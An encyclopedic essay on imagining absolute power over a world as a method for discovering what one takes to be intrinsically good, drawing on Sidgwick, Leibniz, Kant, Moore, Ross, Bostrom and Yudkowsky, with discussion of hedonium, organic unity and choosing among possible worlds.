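# Imagining absolute power over a world as a way to find out what one takes the ultimate good to be

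## What the thought experiment asks

The absolute-power thought experiment is a method in ethics in which a person imagines being able to create or arrange a world at will, and takes the choice they would make as evidence of what they value for its own sake. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, posed one version in a 2008 blog post, *Not Taking Over the World*, but the practice of testing values on imagined worlds is much older. People use the method to look for the *ultimate good*, meaning whatever is worth having or bringing about for its own sake, and for whose sake other things are worth having.

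Suppose someone gives you an uninhabited galaxy and machines that can turn its stars and planets into *computronium*, matter arranged to do as much computing as physics allows. You can run any minds you choose on this computronium. You need nothing from the galaxy, and nobody will reward or blame you for what you do with it. You could fill it with minds that feel only intense pleasure, with mathematicians, or with a few billion quiet villages, or you could leave the stars as they are. Which do you choose, and what about that world makes you choose it?

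### The procedure

Ordinary choices are poor evidence of what someone takes the ultimate good to be, because people choose most things for the sake of something else. Someone may take a dull job only for the salary, and want the salary only to buy a house near her sister. Seeing her take the job tells us little about what she ultimately values. The thought experiment removes such instrumental reasons in five steps.

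1. Remove the practical limits. Resources, technique and time are no obstacle, and nothing in the new world needs defending or repairing.
2. Choose a world, in as much detail as you can manage.
3. Take each feature of that world and ask whether you would keep it if it led to nothing further.
4. Vary one feature at a time, holding everything else fixed, and see whether your preference changes.
5. State the principle that fits your choices, and try it on worlds you have not yet considered.

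Absolute power would remove the practical necessities of life, and much of what people now do would lose its point. Some of it may have no other point. In Clearer Thinking's podcast interview *The path to utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares these necessities, such as paying the rent and brushing one's teeth, to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds the soft parts together and gives them shape. But a chooser with absolute power could also put obstacles back. Bostrom's example is golf, where the player wants to get the ball into the hole with a club, even though carrying it there by hand would be easier. If you would build difficulty into a world that didn't need it, you probably value something about overcoming difficulty besides the results.

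The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) illustrates the third step with a dialogue. Someone asks whether it is good to help people in need. You say yes, because it is good that their needs be met. Asked why that is good, you might say that it brings them pleasure. The next question is "What's good about that?" The answers have to stop somewhere, at a thing whose goodness does not come from the goodness of anything else. That thing has *intrinsic value*, the value a thing has in itself, apart from what it leads to. In his isolation test, the philosopher G. E. Moore made the question more precise by asking what value a thing would have if it existed quite alone.

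A feature can pass the third step and still be useful. Friendship, for example, makes people happier and may also be worth having for its own sake. To apply the step, you have to imagine the friendship without its effects and judge what remains, which is different from imagining that friendship does not matter.

Bostrom works through something like the fourth step in the interview. He starts with raw pleasure, which he thinks people dismiss too quickly. He then adds what he calls experience texture, so that the pleasure comes from contemplating beauty or understanding a truth. Next he adds goals that people set themselves, as in games, and then purposes that arise because other people want something from us in particular, as when a tradition counts as continued only if human beings carry it on. He finds the world more attractive with each addition. *Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, a blog post about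 his 2024 book on the same subject, quotes him comparing the book to a particle accelerator in which he smashes values into one another to study their composition.

Bostrom's comparison between the richer world and pleasure alone is a good one, but its details can distort the answer. He pictures the pleasure as belonging to a drug user on a flea-infested mattress in a dark room. Many listeners will prefer the richer world, some of them because of the mattress. A cleaner comparison would give both worlds equally pleasant surroundings and the same amount of pleasure, and would change only whether the pleasure is pleasure *in* something. Someone who still prefers the world with pleasure in something has learned that pleasure is not all they care about. The amounts have to be equal because otherwise they may prefer the richer life simply because it seems more enjoyable.

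### Ultimate good and the means to it

In *Methods of Ethics*, the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick gives the fullest classical account of what the chooser is looking for. He observes that "good" often means only fit for a purpose, as a good gun is good for shooting, but that it cannot mean this when we apply it to the ends themselves. He considers the proposal, taken from Hobbes, that a person's good is whatever that person desires, and finds two faults in it. What we desire may disappoint us when we get it, so desire points only to "apparent" good. Sensible people also train themselves to stop wanting what they cannot have, such as fine weather or perfect health, without coming to think these things any less good.

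His repair is to move from the desired to the desirable. A thing is desirable in proportion to how strongly a person would desire it if they judged that they could get it by their own action and had a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual, of what having it would be like. Absolute power meets the first condition by stipulation. Nobody then has a reason to stop wanting a thing because it is out of reach, which is a large part of why the thought experiment is worth doing. Absolute power does not meet the second condition, because you could own a galaxy without knowing how it would feel to be one of the minds in it. A commenter on a later rerun of Yudkowsky's post made much the same complaint, that omnipotence is of little use without omniscience.

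Sidgwick then adds that a person who never regrets a choice may still have chosen badly, because some choices change what a person is able to want. A man may sink into the life of "a contented pig" and die without ever wishing for anything better, and we usually think this makes his case worse. So a person has to compare all the possible lives from where they stand now, before any of those lives has changed what they want. Similarly, if you designed the galaxy's inhabitants to approve of whatever you gave them, their approval would be weak evidence that you had given them something good.

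So far this concerns one person's own good. Sidgwick explains good without qualification by asking what a rational being would desire and seek to realise if it had an equal concern for all existence. Such a being is in nearly the same position as someone who has been given a galaxy and needs nothing from it.

Philosophers disagree about what such a being would choose, but three kinds of answer are common. *Hedonism* is the view that only pleasure is good in itself and only pain is bad in itself. Sidgwick, a hedonist, used "pleasure" broadly, for any feeling that is desirable as feeling. He thought that when we "sit down in a cool hour" we can justify the importance we give to knowledge, beauty or freedom only by what they do for the happiness of sentient beings. A hedonist with absolute power over a galaxy would keep art and friendship only as long as they were efficient sources of pleasure.

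*Desire theory* holds that a life goes well to the extent that the person's desires are satisfied. Some desires are about the world outside the person's head, so they can go unsatisfied without the life feeling any different. Sidgwick describes a man who prefers knowing a painful truth to believing a comfortable fiction. If he later learns that what he took for truth was false, he will think his preference was mistaken, though the original experience has not changed. On a desire theory, he did not get what he wanted. The example also illustrates the fourth step, since it varies whether the belief is true and keeps the experience the same.

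According to a *plural theory*, several things are good in themselves, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces one of the longest such lists, by William Frankena, which includes life, health, truth, beauty, love, just distribution, adventure, novelty and a good reputation. Many people would put a similar variety of things in their galaxy, but the list gives them no way to decide how much of the galaxy to devote to each. Sidgwick thought this a serious defect, because a pluralist needs a standard for weighing truth against beauty, and both against happiness. He could neither find nor construct one that he thought worth serious consideration.

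### Simulated minds and hedonium

A *simulated mind* is a mind produced by running a computation. Simulated minds matter to the thought experiment because the chooser can finely control how many there are, what they feel and what they can think about. At the extreme, the chooser could use that control to create *hedonium*, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible per unit of resources. The EA Forum's entry on hedonium traces the term to a 2012 essay by Carl Shulman. Hedonium is also called *utilitronium*, though some writers use that word more broadly for whatever a utilitarian takes to be the final bearer of value.

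Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, describes how a machine with hedonism as its final goal might make hedonium. It would build computronium and use it to run digital minds in states of euphoria. To get more pleasure from the same matter, it could leave out memory, sensory perception, language and the capacity to plan, if pleasure does not need them. It might also simulate the minds coarsely, replace repeated computations with a lookup table, or let many minds share most of their underlying machinery. The result would have little in common with a happy person, which makes hedonium a useful test. A hedonist has no objection in principle to any of these cuts, so someone who objects to one should be able to say what it removed that mattered.

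The exercise assumes that simulated minds are conscious, meaning that there is something it is like to be them, but nobody has established this. *Illusionists should try to build hedonium* points out that nobody has built hedonium or even drawn up a plan for building it. The post also cites, as some encouragement, a figure that 55 percent of philosophers of mind are physicalists, who believe that mental states are physical states. This is weaker support than it looks, because a physicalist can hold that consciousness depends on the particular chemistry of brains, in which case running the right program on other matter would produce no experience.

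The assumption that hedonium is conscious makes a great difference to the choice. On reflection, Sidgwick could find nothing that seemed good out of relation to some consciousness or feeling. He thought it would not be rational to produce even beauty if no one could ever contemplate it. If he is right, a galaxy filled with unconscious computation is worth no more than one filled with gravel. People may therefore recoil from hedonium because they suspect it isn't conscious, and not because of what they take the ultimate good to be. To test their values, they have to assume that it is conscious and see whether they are still reluctant.

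### Four questions that are easy to confuse

"Which world would you choose?" can mean at least four things: which world is best, which you would like to look at, which you would like to live in, or which you are permitted to make. Only the first question bears directly on the ultimate good, and people switch from it to the others without noticing.

In a variant of the case, a convinced hedonist controls the galaxy, which contains one inhabited planet whose people want to be left alone. She thinks the best world would be one in which the whole galaxy, including the planet, is hedonium, because that arrangement contains the most pleasure. She would not enjoy looking at it, since it would be the same everywhere, and would rather watch rival empires at war. But she does not want to live in the middle of a war, or to become hedonium, which would keep neither her memories nor her friends, so for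 herself she picks a pleasant town by the sea. She may well also think that she has no right to dismantle the planet, whatever would replace it, and so may build only in the empty systems. Her four answers are consistent because they address different questions: which world is best, which she would most like to look at, which she would most like to live in, and which she may create.

Sidgwick gives a good example of how looking misleads. He says that certain kinds of wickedness have their own splendour, and cites Renan's remark that Cesare Borgia's career was beautiful like a storm or an abyss. Removing the wickedness would spoil the effect. A chooser drawn to a world full of war and intrigue may be responding as a spectator, while the inhabitants would have to suffer the war and intrigue.

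Imagining yourself living in a world raises a different problem, because something can be good for a person without being good in itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a villain named John. His health is good for him, but you may still deny that it is good in itself that he is healthy. Similarly, a world might suit you perfectly and still be bad, or be excellent and have no place for you. Bostrom remarks that by and large you would not want to live in any of the utopias people have tried to describe so far, and that they come out too pat, like a plastic toy. This is a fair reason to doubt that they are as good as their authors supposed, but it isn't proof, because the dislike may come from how far such a life is from your current projects and attachments.

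Sidgwick notes that to call conduct right is to recognise an authoritative prescription to do it, whereas we can call something good without deciding whether we ought to prefer it to other goods. Consequentialism, an influential view, links the two by holding that the rightness of an act depends only on whether its results are at least as good as those of any alternative. If the hedonist with the galaxy accepted that view in its simplest form, she would have to convert the planet. But she would need an argument about right action to reach that conclusion, because it doesn't follow from her opinion about which world is best. Sidgwick himself held that we cannot work out right conduct in practice until we have settled what the ultimate good is. That is a reason to ask about the good first, but not to treat the two questions as one.

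The thought experiment directly addresses only what the chooser takes to be good, which may differ from what is actually good. Sidgwick thinks you are the final judge of what pleases you, at least among pleasures you have had. But when you call something good, you claim that it meets a standard valid for everyone, and you can be wrong about that. His example is a connoisseur who can still rank wines correctly after his enjoyment of them has faded.

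Whether a choice of worlds can reveal anything beyond the chooser's own desires depends partly on how a person's good is defined, which is disputed. Sidgwick grants that one could define it entirely in terms of fact, as what the person would now desire if they accurately foresaw and fully imagined where every course would lead. On that definition, someone with perfect foresight and imagination could not choose wrongly about their own good, and the only worry would be that real choosers are badly informed. He prefers to define it as what they would desire if their desires were in harmony with reason, which allows even a perfectly informed chooser to be wrong. Two people who fill their galaxies differently, one with hedonium and the other with scholars, may have found out that they disagree about value, but not whether either of them is mistaken.

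## Choosing which world should exist: Leibniz, Kant, Moore and Ross

Theologians asked why God made this world rather than another long before anyone imagined remaking a galaxy with advanced technology. They assumed that God knew what was good and chose accordingly, so they could reason from the good to the choice. Someone who uses the absolute-power thought experiment instead infers what they take to be good from what they would choose. Both need to know what could make one world more worth creating than another.

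### The world a perfect creator would pick

The best-known theological answer comes from the philosopher and mathematician Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz (1646–1716). In his *Discourse on Metaphysics*, he holds that God chose the order that is "at once simplest in general rules and richest in phenomena" (Jonathan Bennett's modernised translation, 2004). Leibniz compares this order to a curve that is easy to construct but has admirable and far-reaching properties.

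Order alone would not have narrowed God's choice, because Leibniz thinks any world God could have made would have been regular in some way. Similarly, if you scatter dots on a page at random, some formula will generate a line that passes through all of them in the order you drew them. The best world stands out because simple rules produce so much in it. In *The Ultimate Origin of Things*, Leibniz compares this to constructing the most pleasing building possible on a given plot, with as many rooms as the site will take. For the world, this means fitting in as great a variety of kinds of thing as possible.

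Leibniz admits that creation takes God no effort, since God has only to decree it. But he argues that a wise creator would still treat each separate decree as something like an expense, because it is more reasonable to use fewer, just as astronomers prefer the simplest system. This argument is not very persuasive, because astronomers like simple theories partly for practical reasons. Simple theories are easier to use and check, which doesn't matter to an all-knowing being. Someone with absolute power who would still give up some happiness or beauty to get simpler laws must value simplicity for its own sake, and it isn't obvious that many people do.

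Leibniz also says that the happiness of minds is God's principal aim, which he pursues as far as the general harmony permits. Leibniz expected this standard to agree with his other one, variety under simple rules, because the perfections of minds hardly obstruct one another and often help, as when virtue makes people better friends. But the two could conflict if you were choosing how to fill a galaxy. Hedonium might contain more happiness than anything else you could build, but a galaxy filled with it would repeat one thing and have almost none of the variety that Leibniz admired. If you would choose a more varied galaxy when both contained the same amount of happiness, you give variety some weight of its own.

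Leibniz rejected the view, which he found in Descartes, that things are good only because God chose them. He argued that God would then be equally praiseworthy for doing the opposite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Leibniz on the Problem of Evil* quotes his remark that even God "discovers" that some things are better than others. We can learn about the good from the thought experiment only if we likewise assume that things aren't good just because someone chooses them. If a galaxy became good merely because you picked it, your choice would be evidence only of what you wanted.

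Leibniz also thought that a perfect maker always chooses the best. According to Daily Philosophy's *A Philosophy Written in the Mountains*, the philosopher Malebranche held that God could have made a more perfect world and chose not to. Leibniz replied that anyone who acts less perfectly than he could acts imperfectly, just as we find fault with an architect by showing that he could have done better. Leibniz's view assumes that there is a best world to choose, which some of his opponents denied.

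The amount of suffering in the world is the obvious difficulty for this view. In his mature work, Leibniz denied that a world without sin and suffering would have been better, because he thought this world, evils included, is better as a whole than any alternative. Earlier he had compared sin to a dissonant chord that makes a piece more beautiful once the music resolves it. His main reason for these views was that a perfect being would have chosen only the best. Someone who doesn't assume a perfect creator has to compare a world with evil to one without it and judge whether the evil makes the first world better.

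### Kant's world-maker

In the preface to *Religion within the Limits of Reason Alone* (1793), also translated as *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason*, Kant describes a man who honours the moral law. Kant thinks this man can scarcely avoid wondering what sort of world he would create, guided by practical reason, if he had the power. In Theodore Greene and Hoyt Hudson's translation, the man imagines "a world into which, moreover, he would place himself as a member".

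According to Kant, if the man were given the choice, he would choose the *highest good*, a world in which people are happy in proportion to their obedience to duty. He would also will that such a world come into existence, because the moral law requires us to realise the highest good we can. He would will this even knowing that he might lose much of his own happiness, since happiness in that world depends on meeting the demands of morality and he might fail to meet them.

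It matters that the designer will be a member of the world he chooses, because he may then suffer under its justice himself. A designer who stays outside can favour strict justice without risk, perhaps because he likes tidy arrangements or enjoys seeing other people get what they deserve. One who has to live in the world has a motive to prefer a more forgiving one. If he chooses the strict world anyway, we have better evidence that he chose it because he thought it best. Kant says that the designer makes this judgement with complete impartiality, as though someone else had made it, and yet as his own.

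Placing the chooser in the world he chooses would be a poor test of a man who was sure of his own virtue, since he would expect to benefit from the arrangement. It can also distort the answer of someone less scrupulous than Kant's man, because he may simply design the world that would suit him. Including the chooser therefore helps when he stands to lose by his choice, but otherwise it mostly introduces self-interest.

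Kant, however, imagined a world-maker who already honours the moral law, and meant to show that such a person needs some conception of a final end for his duties. He was not trying to discover what is good. He thought morality can tell us our duty without reference to an end. On his view, I can know whether I should testify truthfully in court without asking what my testimony will achieve. The idea of the highest good, he writes, "arises out of morality and is not its basis". A hedonist would not accept that the moral law comes first. If two worlds had the same total happiness, but happiness was distributed by merit in one and at random in the other, she would think them equally good. Kant gives her no argument for preferring the first, but his passage does suggest the comparison, and anyone who prefers the first world learns that they care about more than total happiness.

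### Moore's two worlds

In *Principia Ethica*, Moore (1903) separates two questions that he thought philosophers had nearly always confused: what kinds of thing ought to exist for their own sakes, and what actions we ought to perform. We can answer the second only if we know what our actions will cause as well as what is good. Answers to the first cannot be proved, he says, and we can guard against error only by making sure we are considering that question and no other. His imaginary worlds are a way to do this, and they also remove the uncertainty about causes, because we stipulate what each choice would bring about.

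The most famous pair of worlds appears in the book's third chapter, *Hedonism*, where Moore attacks Sidgwick's claim that it would not be rational to produce beauty that no human being could ever contemplate. Sidgwick had used the claim to exclude everything outside human existence from the ultimate good. Moore answered that he did consider producing such beauty rational, and asked his readers to imagine two worlds.

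Moore's first world is as beautiful as you can imagine. It contains whatever you most admire on earth, such as mountains, rivers, the sea, trees, sunsets, stars and the moon, combined so that each thing adds to the beauty of the rest. The second is the ugliest world you can conceive, "simply one heap of filth". It contains everything that most disgusts us and has no redeeming feature. No human being has ever lived in either world or ever could, so no one will see and enjoy the beauty of the first or hate the foulness of the second.

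Moore thinks it is not irrational to hold that it is better for the beautiful world to exist than the ugly one. He suggests it would be well "to do what we could to produce it rather than the other", and says that if nothing better were attainable, we would have a positive duty to make the world more beautiful. He grants that in real life we would always have something more important to do, and that the beautiful world would be better still with people in it to enjoy it. But if the beautiful world is better by itself, its existence adds something to the whole however many people enjoy it, and Sidgwick's exclusion fails.

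One weakness of Moore's case is that it excludes only human beings, although Sidgwick's claim left room for value in relation to "some consciousness or feeling" of any kind. To test that claim, we have to exclude animals and every other observer too. Another weakness is that we can't easily leave ourselves out, because the second world contains what is disgusting *to us*, and we imagine it by imagining that we see or smell it.

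Moore's comparison also leaves open whether beauty is good or ugliness is bad. Someone could prefer the beautiful world because they think unseen filth is bad, while thinking unseen mountains are worth nothing. Adding a third, empty world separates these possibilities. If you would create the beautiful world rather than the empty one, you think unseen beauty is good. If you would choose the empty world over the filthy one, but not the beautiful world over the empty one, you have found something bad but not yet anything good.

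The step from "better that it exist" to "produce it" also needs support. In 1903, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005) explains, Moore based it on a definition, taking "one ought to do this" to mean that doing it will produce the most good possible. Bertrand Russell soon persuaded him that this was a mistake, because "we ought to do what produces the most good" doesn't just mean that what produces the most good produces the most good. Moore afterwards held that the link was a substantive and self-evident truth, but allowed that people could coherently reject it. The step is easier than usual in the case of the two worlds, because neither has inhabitants whom the maker could wrong.

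Could we run the definition the other way, and say that the better of two worlds just is the one that a maker ought to create? In an unfinished preface to a second edition, Moore allowed that defining good by way of "ought" would not affect the essence of his theory. But in his 1942 "Reply to My Critics" he continued to prefer the view that good is a simple concept, which we cannot define in terms of what anyone ought to do. On that view, a maker ought to create the better world *because* it is better. Imagining the choice can help us find out which world is better, but it doesn't tell us what "better" means. (Some philosophers doubt that calling a whole world good means anything.)

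Moore soon retreated from his verdict on the two worlds. Later in *Principia Ethica* he said that beauty on its own has at most little value and may have none. In his next book, *Ethics* (1912), he held that every intrinsic good involves some state of consciousness, and perhaps pleasure too, which is close to the position he had attacked. When he reprinted *Principia Ethica* in 1922, he said that he still agreed with its main tendency and conclusions, but that if he began to correct it he would have to rewrite it. He had presented the two worlds as an extreme case in which he hoped others would agree with him. If he could change his mind even about this, others should probably not be very confident in their first reaction to it, though his retreat doesn't prove that his first verdict was wrong.

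### The isolation test and organic unity

Moore's comparison of the two worlds is one use of his isolation test, which he thought was the only safe way to judge pleasure. He is sure we would not think it a very good thing if only consciousness of pleasure existed, however much of it there was.

Moore found a forerunner of this test in Plato's dialogue *Philebus*, which he quotes at length in *Hedonism*. Protarchus says he would gladly spend his whole life enjoying the greatest pleasures and would need nothing else. Socrates then asks him to imagine that life without intelligence, memory, knowledge or true opinion. Protarchus could not know that he was pleased, remember past pleasure or expect more, and would be living the life of an oyster. He admits he has no answer. The oyster's life is much like hedonium, which may also lack memory and the capacity to plan. A hedonist can reply that such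 a life seems poor only because it is dull to think about, and that it would not be dull to live.

If you agree with Moore about pleasure on its own, you might then test knowledge or the contemplation of beautiful things in the same way, and find that these also seem worth little without any pleasure. This doesn't show that nothing is worth much. Moore's explanation is what he called *organic unity*, the idea that a whole can be worth more or less than the sum of the values its parts have separately.

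Moore's example in *Hedonism* is the enjoyment of beauty, which consists of contemplating a beautiful thing and taking pleasure in it. Sidgwick had argued that contemplation without the pleasure is not desirable in itself, so the value must lie in the pleasure. Moore replied that this does not follow, because the value may belong to the combination of the two.

Suppose contemplation without pleasure is worth 0, pleasure without contemplation is worth 1, and the enjoyment of beauty, which combines them, is worth 10. On Sidgwick's argument, all 10 come from the pleasure, but the pleasure is worth only 1 in isolation. The other 9 are what Moore called the value of the whole "as a whole". In general, if two parts are worth *a* and *b* on their own, the whole is worth *a* + *b* + *c*, where *c* may be positive, negative or zero.

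So a part that is worthless alone may be essential to a valuable whole. Contemplation scores 0 on the isolation test, but a maker who left it out of the world for that reason would be left with 1 instead of 10. To avoid this, she must also test removing the part from the whole while leaving everything else as it was. The results of this second test aren't shares of the value either, since removing the pleasure loses 10 and removing the contemplation loses 9, which makes 19 in a whole worth only 10. Both numbers are correct measures of what would be lost without each part, but they don't measure how much of the value each part contains.

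Because of organic unity, beautiful things can also still matter to a maker despite Moore's later doubts about the value of unseen beauty. In *Principia Ethica* he held that admiring a beautiful thing is much better when the thing exists and causes the admiration than when it is imaginary. The thing may be worth nothing by itself and still be necessary for the extra value. A maker who gave each mind a private hallucination of a mountain range would lose that value, even if the minds could never tell the difference.

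Comparing whole worlds has an advantage here, because there is nothing outside a world for it to combine with. If you judge one complete world better than another, you have already taken every combination inside them into account. You can still go wrong when you explain the judgement by giving each ingredient a fixed value and adding these up.

Leibniz's dissonant chord fits this account, since a part that is bad alone might increase the value of the whole. Moore accepted some cases of this kind. He thought that vice and pain are both bad, but that it is better on the whole for a vicious person to suffer punishment than to escape it. Yet he did not accept Leibniz's conclusion about the world. He thought that compassion for someone in pain is good, but not good enough to make up for the pain, so we have no reason to think that an ideal world must contain suffering for the sake of compassion.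 He said that no argument of this sort justifies even the smallest evil in the world. On his view, someone with absolute power should leave out the pain and do without the compassion.

### When value depends on context

Moore's account assumes that a thing's intrinsic value depends only on its intrinsic properties, those it has apart from its relations to anything else. Other philosophers reject this assumption. On Moore's view, a part keeps the same intrinsic value wherever we put it, and any extra value belongs to the whole. It therefore makes sense to consider a thing in isolation, because removing its surroundings cannot change its intrinsic value.

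The objection is that value varies with context. *Value Theory* (2014) contrasts Moore's strict view with a looser one, on which a thing's intrinsic goodness is the part of the world's overall goodness that is located in it, whatever that goodness depends on. Its example is someone who thinks pleasure is good only when a morally virtuous person feels it. Kant similarly thinks skill in the arts and sciences is good only if its use does not conflict with the moral law. On the looser view, pleasure itself can be good in a virtuous life and worthless in another. Moore has to say that the pleasure is worth the same in both lives, and that the virtuous life contains a further good made up of virtue and pleasure together.

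The two accounts can give every world the same total value and so imply the same choices. If a whole has an extra value *c*, Moore adds it to the whole, and his opponent adds it to one of the parts. The accounts differ about where the value is, and sometimes one description seems closer to what we think. When a sadist enjoys hurting someone, it seems natural to say that the pleasure itself is bad. But deserved punishment seems to fit Moore's account better. If a guilty person's pain became good, the right response would be joy alone, whereas most of us think some sorrow is appropriate even when justice is done.

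The disagreement is serious for the isolation test. If value depends on context, a universe that contains only pleasure is just one more context, and a very strange one. We can't infer what pleasure is worth in a friendship or a concert hall from how little it would be worth there. Someone who takes this objection seriously can still use the absolute-power thought experiment, but should compare complete worlds and be wary of drawing conclusions about an ingredient from what it would be worth alone.

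### Ross's two worlds

In *The Right and the Good* (1930), W. D. Ross asks us to compare two worlds that contain equal amounts of pleasure. The people in one are thoroughly virtuous in their actions and dispositions, and the people in the other are vicious. If you think the virtuous world is better, you do not think that pleasure is the only good.

Ross's experiment is better than Moore's because it holds pleasure fixed, and pleasure is the one thing a hedonist cares about. Ross's two worlds are supposed to differ only in virtue, whereas Moore's beautiful and ugly worlds differ in almost every respect. But it takes some effort to imagine Ross's worlds as equally pleasant. Vicious people usually make one another miserable, so many readers will suspect that the virtuous world is happier. To set up the case properly, we have to suppose that the vicious world is extraordinarily lucky: people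 constantly try to cheat and injure one another, but their schemes fail harmlessly and everyone enjoys the scheming. A hedonist will say that our preference for the virtuous world is a habit we formed in a world where vice does harm.

The source of the pleasure matters as well. If the vicious people enjoy cruelty, the two worlds contain different kinds of pleasure, and we may be reacting to the nastiness of the pleasures more than to the vice. Ross treated pleasure as good only other things being equal, so on his view cruel pleasures can be bad. We can remove the difference in pleasures by supposing that everyone in both worlds gets their pleasure from food and warm weather, and that the vicious people have cruel characters but take no pleasure in acting on them.

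We can find out how much the virtue is worth by taking pleasure away from the virtuous world a little at a time until we no longer prefer it. Ross thought we would never reach that point because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of his view, no amount of pleasure can outweigh some amount of virtue. This claim is far stronger than the original pair of worlds supports. You can prefer the virtuous world when pleasure is equal and still think that a slight improvement in everyone's character would not be worth a century of dreariness.

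Moore would have chosen the virtuous world too, but for different reasons. He defined virtues as traits that cause good and prevent evil, and denied that they are valuable in themselves. But he thought that loving what is good is good in itself and loving what is evil is bad in itself, and Ross's virtuous people presumably do much more of the former. So two people can agree about which world to create and disagree about what makes it better. Philosophers still disagree, too, about how a world's value depends on what is in it. Oliveira (2016), in *Rossian Totalism About Intrinsic Value*, argues that a widely accepted account has undesirable consequences, and builds a replacement from Ross's ideas about the value of pleasure and how duties bear on one another.

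### What creative power adds to a comparison

Ross asks only which of two worlds is better, and nobody in his example has to create either one. What do we gain by imagining, as Kant does, that we would create the world ourselves?

Imagining that we choose which world exists makes us consider our responsibility for the result. It is harder to say that a world of heroism and struggle is better than a comfortable one when saying so would create the people who lose the struggle. Leibniz took this responsibility seriously even in the case of God. In an early work he wrote that whoever knowingly permits sin, creates the opportunities for it and provokes the will to it, when he could have refrained, counts as its author. He spent much of his career trying to explain why this did not make God guilty. A human with the same power would face the same charge, and imagining this can reveal that a preference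 for the heroic world was only a liking for good stories.

But imagining yourself as the maker can also bring your tastes into the answer. Leibniz was a mathematician, which may have influenced his view that God would want simple rules with rich consequences. Moore thought the highest goods were the enjoyment of beautiful objects and the pleasures of human intercourse, and this view appealed strongly to his friends in the Bloomsbury Group, who were artists and writers. In the chapter *Intrinsic Value*, Moore insists that proving someone desires a thing, or has a certain feeling towards it, is never enough to show that it is intrinsically good, and this also applies to someone imagining they are making a world.

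Having the power to create a world can also give you duties that don't depend on which world is better. You might refuse to create a world in which a few people suffer terribly, even if you thought it better than the alternatives, because *you* would have done that to them. Your own place in the world can also matter. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reading, Ross held in *Foundations of Ethics* that you have a reason to promote other people's pleasure but not your own. If so, your reasons for creating a world depend on whether you will live in it, even when the world is exactly the same.

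One way to detect these influences is to remove the maker again. Suppose one of the two worlds is about to come into existence by chance, nobody will be responsible for it, and you will never see it. Which do you hope it will be? If you would hope for one world but create the other, something about being its maker, such as a duty or a fear of blame, is affecting your choice. A taste is harder to detect this way, because it can affect what you hope for as much as what you would create.

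## Unlimited power and a galaxy with limited resources

Leibniz's God makes a world simply by decreeing it, and Moore and Ross never ask what resources their worlds would require. A galaxy is enormous but finite, and you can't use the same matter for both hedonium and villages. The absolute-power thought experiment therefore comes in two versions. Imagining unlimited power takes away your reasons for making anything other than what you think best, while imagining a limited galaxy makes you decide how much of one good thing you would give up for another.

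### The excuses that disappear

In December 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson were arguing on their shared blog about what would happen if an AI improved itself extremely fast. Hanson warned that many people would regard even a well-intentioned attempt to put such an AI in control of the world as an act of war. Yudkowsky asked in reply how someone who was handed unlimited power could use it without taking over the world.

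Most of Yudkowsky's essay *Not Taking Over the World* rules out excuses. With unlimited power you have nothing to fear from your enemies, so you can't justify crushing them, or even watching them in case they rebel. If you did either anyway, you would be a tyrant who enjoys power. You also can't say that you wanted to help someone but couldn't. The only excuse left for not helping is that you shouldn't, which he thinks is harder to establish.

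He also stipulates that the power works with unlimited precision, so it has no side effects. In his example, Fred the Deranged wants to spend all day giving himself electric shocks. A real legislator might leave Fred alone because any law that stopped him would also let officials bully saner people. With unlimited precision, you could stop Fred without reducing anyone else's liberty. If you would still leave him alone, you think Fred's own liberty matters, but if you would stop him, your reason for leaving him alone before was to protect other people.

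Similarly, if you build an AI, you can't disclaim responsibility for the future by saying that any intelligent being will pursue its own interests. You could have built a device with no feelings or interests that just gave people things. If you created a new kind of person instead, you have to show that this was right. Finally, Yudkowsky removes the known laws of physics and keeps only the condition that every quantity is finite.

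The one excuse these stipulations leave you is that you don't know what would be good, since none of them makes you any wiser.

Yudkowsky treats refusing to use the power as a choice too, quoting the computer scientist Peter Norvig: "Refusing to bet is like refusing to allow time to pass." If you could cure every sick person and did nothing, they would stay sick because of your choice. But he also says that calling this a way of taking over the world stretches the ordinary meaning of the words, and that murderers would still be responsible for their murders. If you did nothing because you didn't trust yourself not to destroy the world, he would sigh and say you had done the right thing, though he doesn't think it is the best use of unlimited power.

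We learn little about what someone values from their refusal to use absolute power until we know the reason for it. Suppose Anna refuses because she is afraid of making things worse, and Ben refuses because he thinks people should run their own lives. If we guaranteed that every change would turn out as intended, Anna would start curing diseases, but Ben might still hold back. In an empty galaxy, Anna would have nobody to cure, and Ben would have no objection to building because he would not be interfering with anyone's life. If he still wanted to leave the stars as they are, he would have discovered a value that his respect for other people's choices can't explain.

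### When more costs nothing

When he was younger, Yudkowsky thought that people should upgrade themselves as quickly as possible to the highest level of intelligence their hardware allowed. Being smart was good, so being as smart as possible seemed best. Then he imagined having infinite computing power. He could always make his mind larger, so "as smart as possible" no longer described a definite goal. He then asked, for the first time, how fast a mind should grow if its life is to go well. He compares the change to being given unlimited ice cream and having to decide what to do with any of it.

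He makes the same point about population. If you would create a quadrillion people, why not a quintillion? He then considers numbers like 3↑↑↑3, which is three to the power of three to the power of three and so on, with more than seven trillion threes. A population of 3↑↑↑↑3 would be larger still and no harder to create. So creating more people can't be the difficult part of the task, and you have to ask what makes an individual life worth living.

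Imagining unlimited power is a good way to unsettle someone who wants intelligence, technology or growth, because these are useful for nearly everything and it is easy to forget to ask what they are for. In a world without practical problems, a mind the size of a moon would need some other purpose. The exercise works less well against a hedonist, who already knows that she wants as many minds as possible, each feeling as much pleasure as it can. With unlimited power she could never finish, since she can name no number at which she should stop, but this doesn't show that she is wrong to think that more pleasure is better.

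### If every world can be improved

Theologians met the hedonist's problem long ago. In *Can God be Free?*, Rowe (2002) attributes to Aquinas the view that for each world God can create, there is a better one he can create instead. For a human being with unlimited power, the view leads to an awkward argument:

1. For every world you could make, there is a better one you could make instead at no extra cost.
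2. It is wrong to make a world if you could make a better one instead at no extra cost.
3. So whichever world you make, you do wrong.

Making nothing doesn't help. If a good world is better than none, you could have improved on nothing as well.

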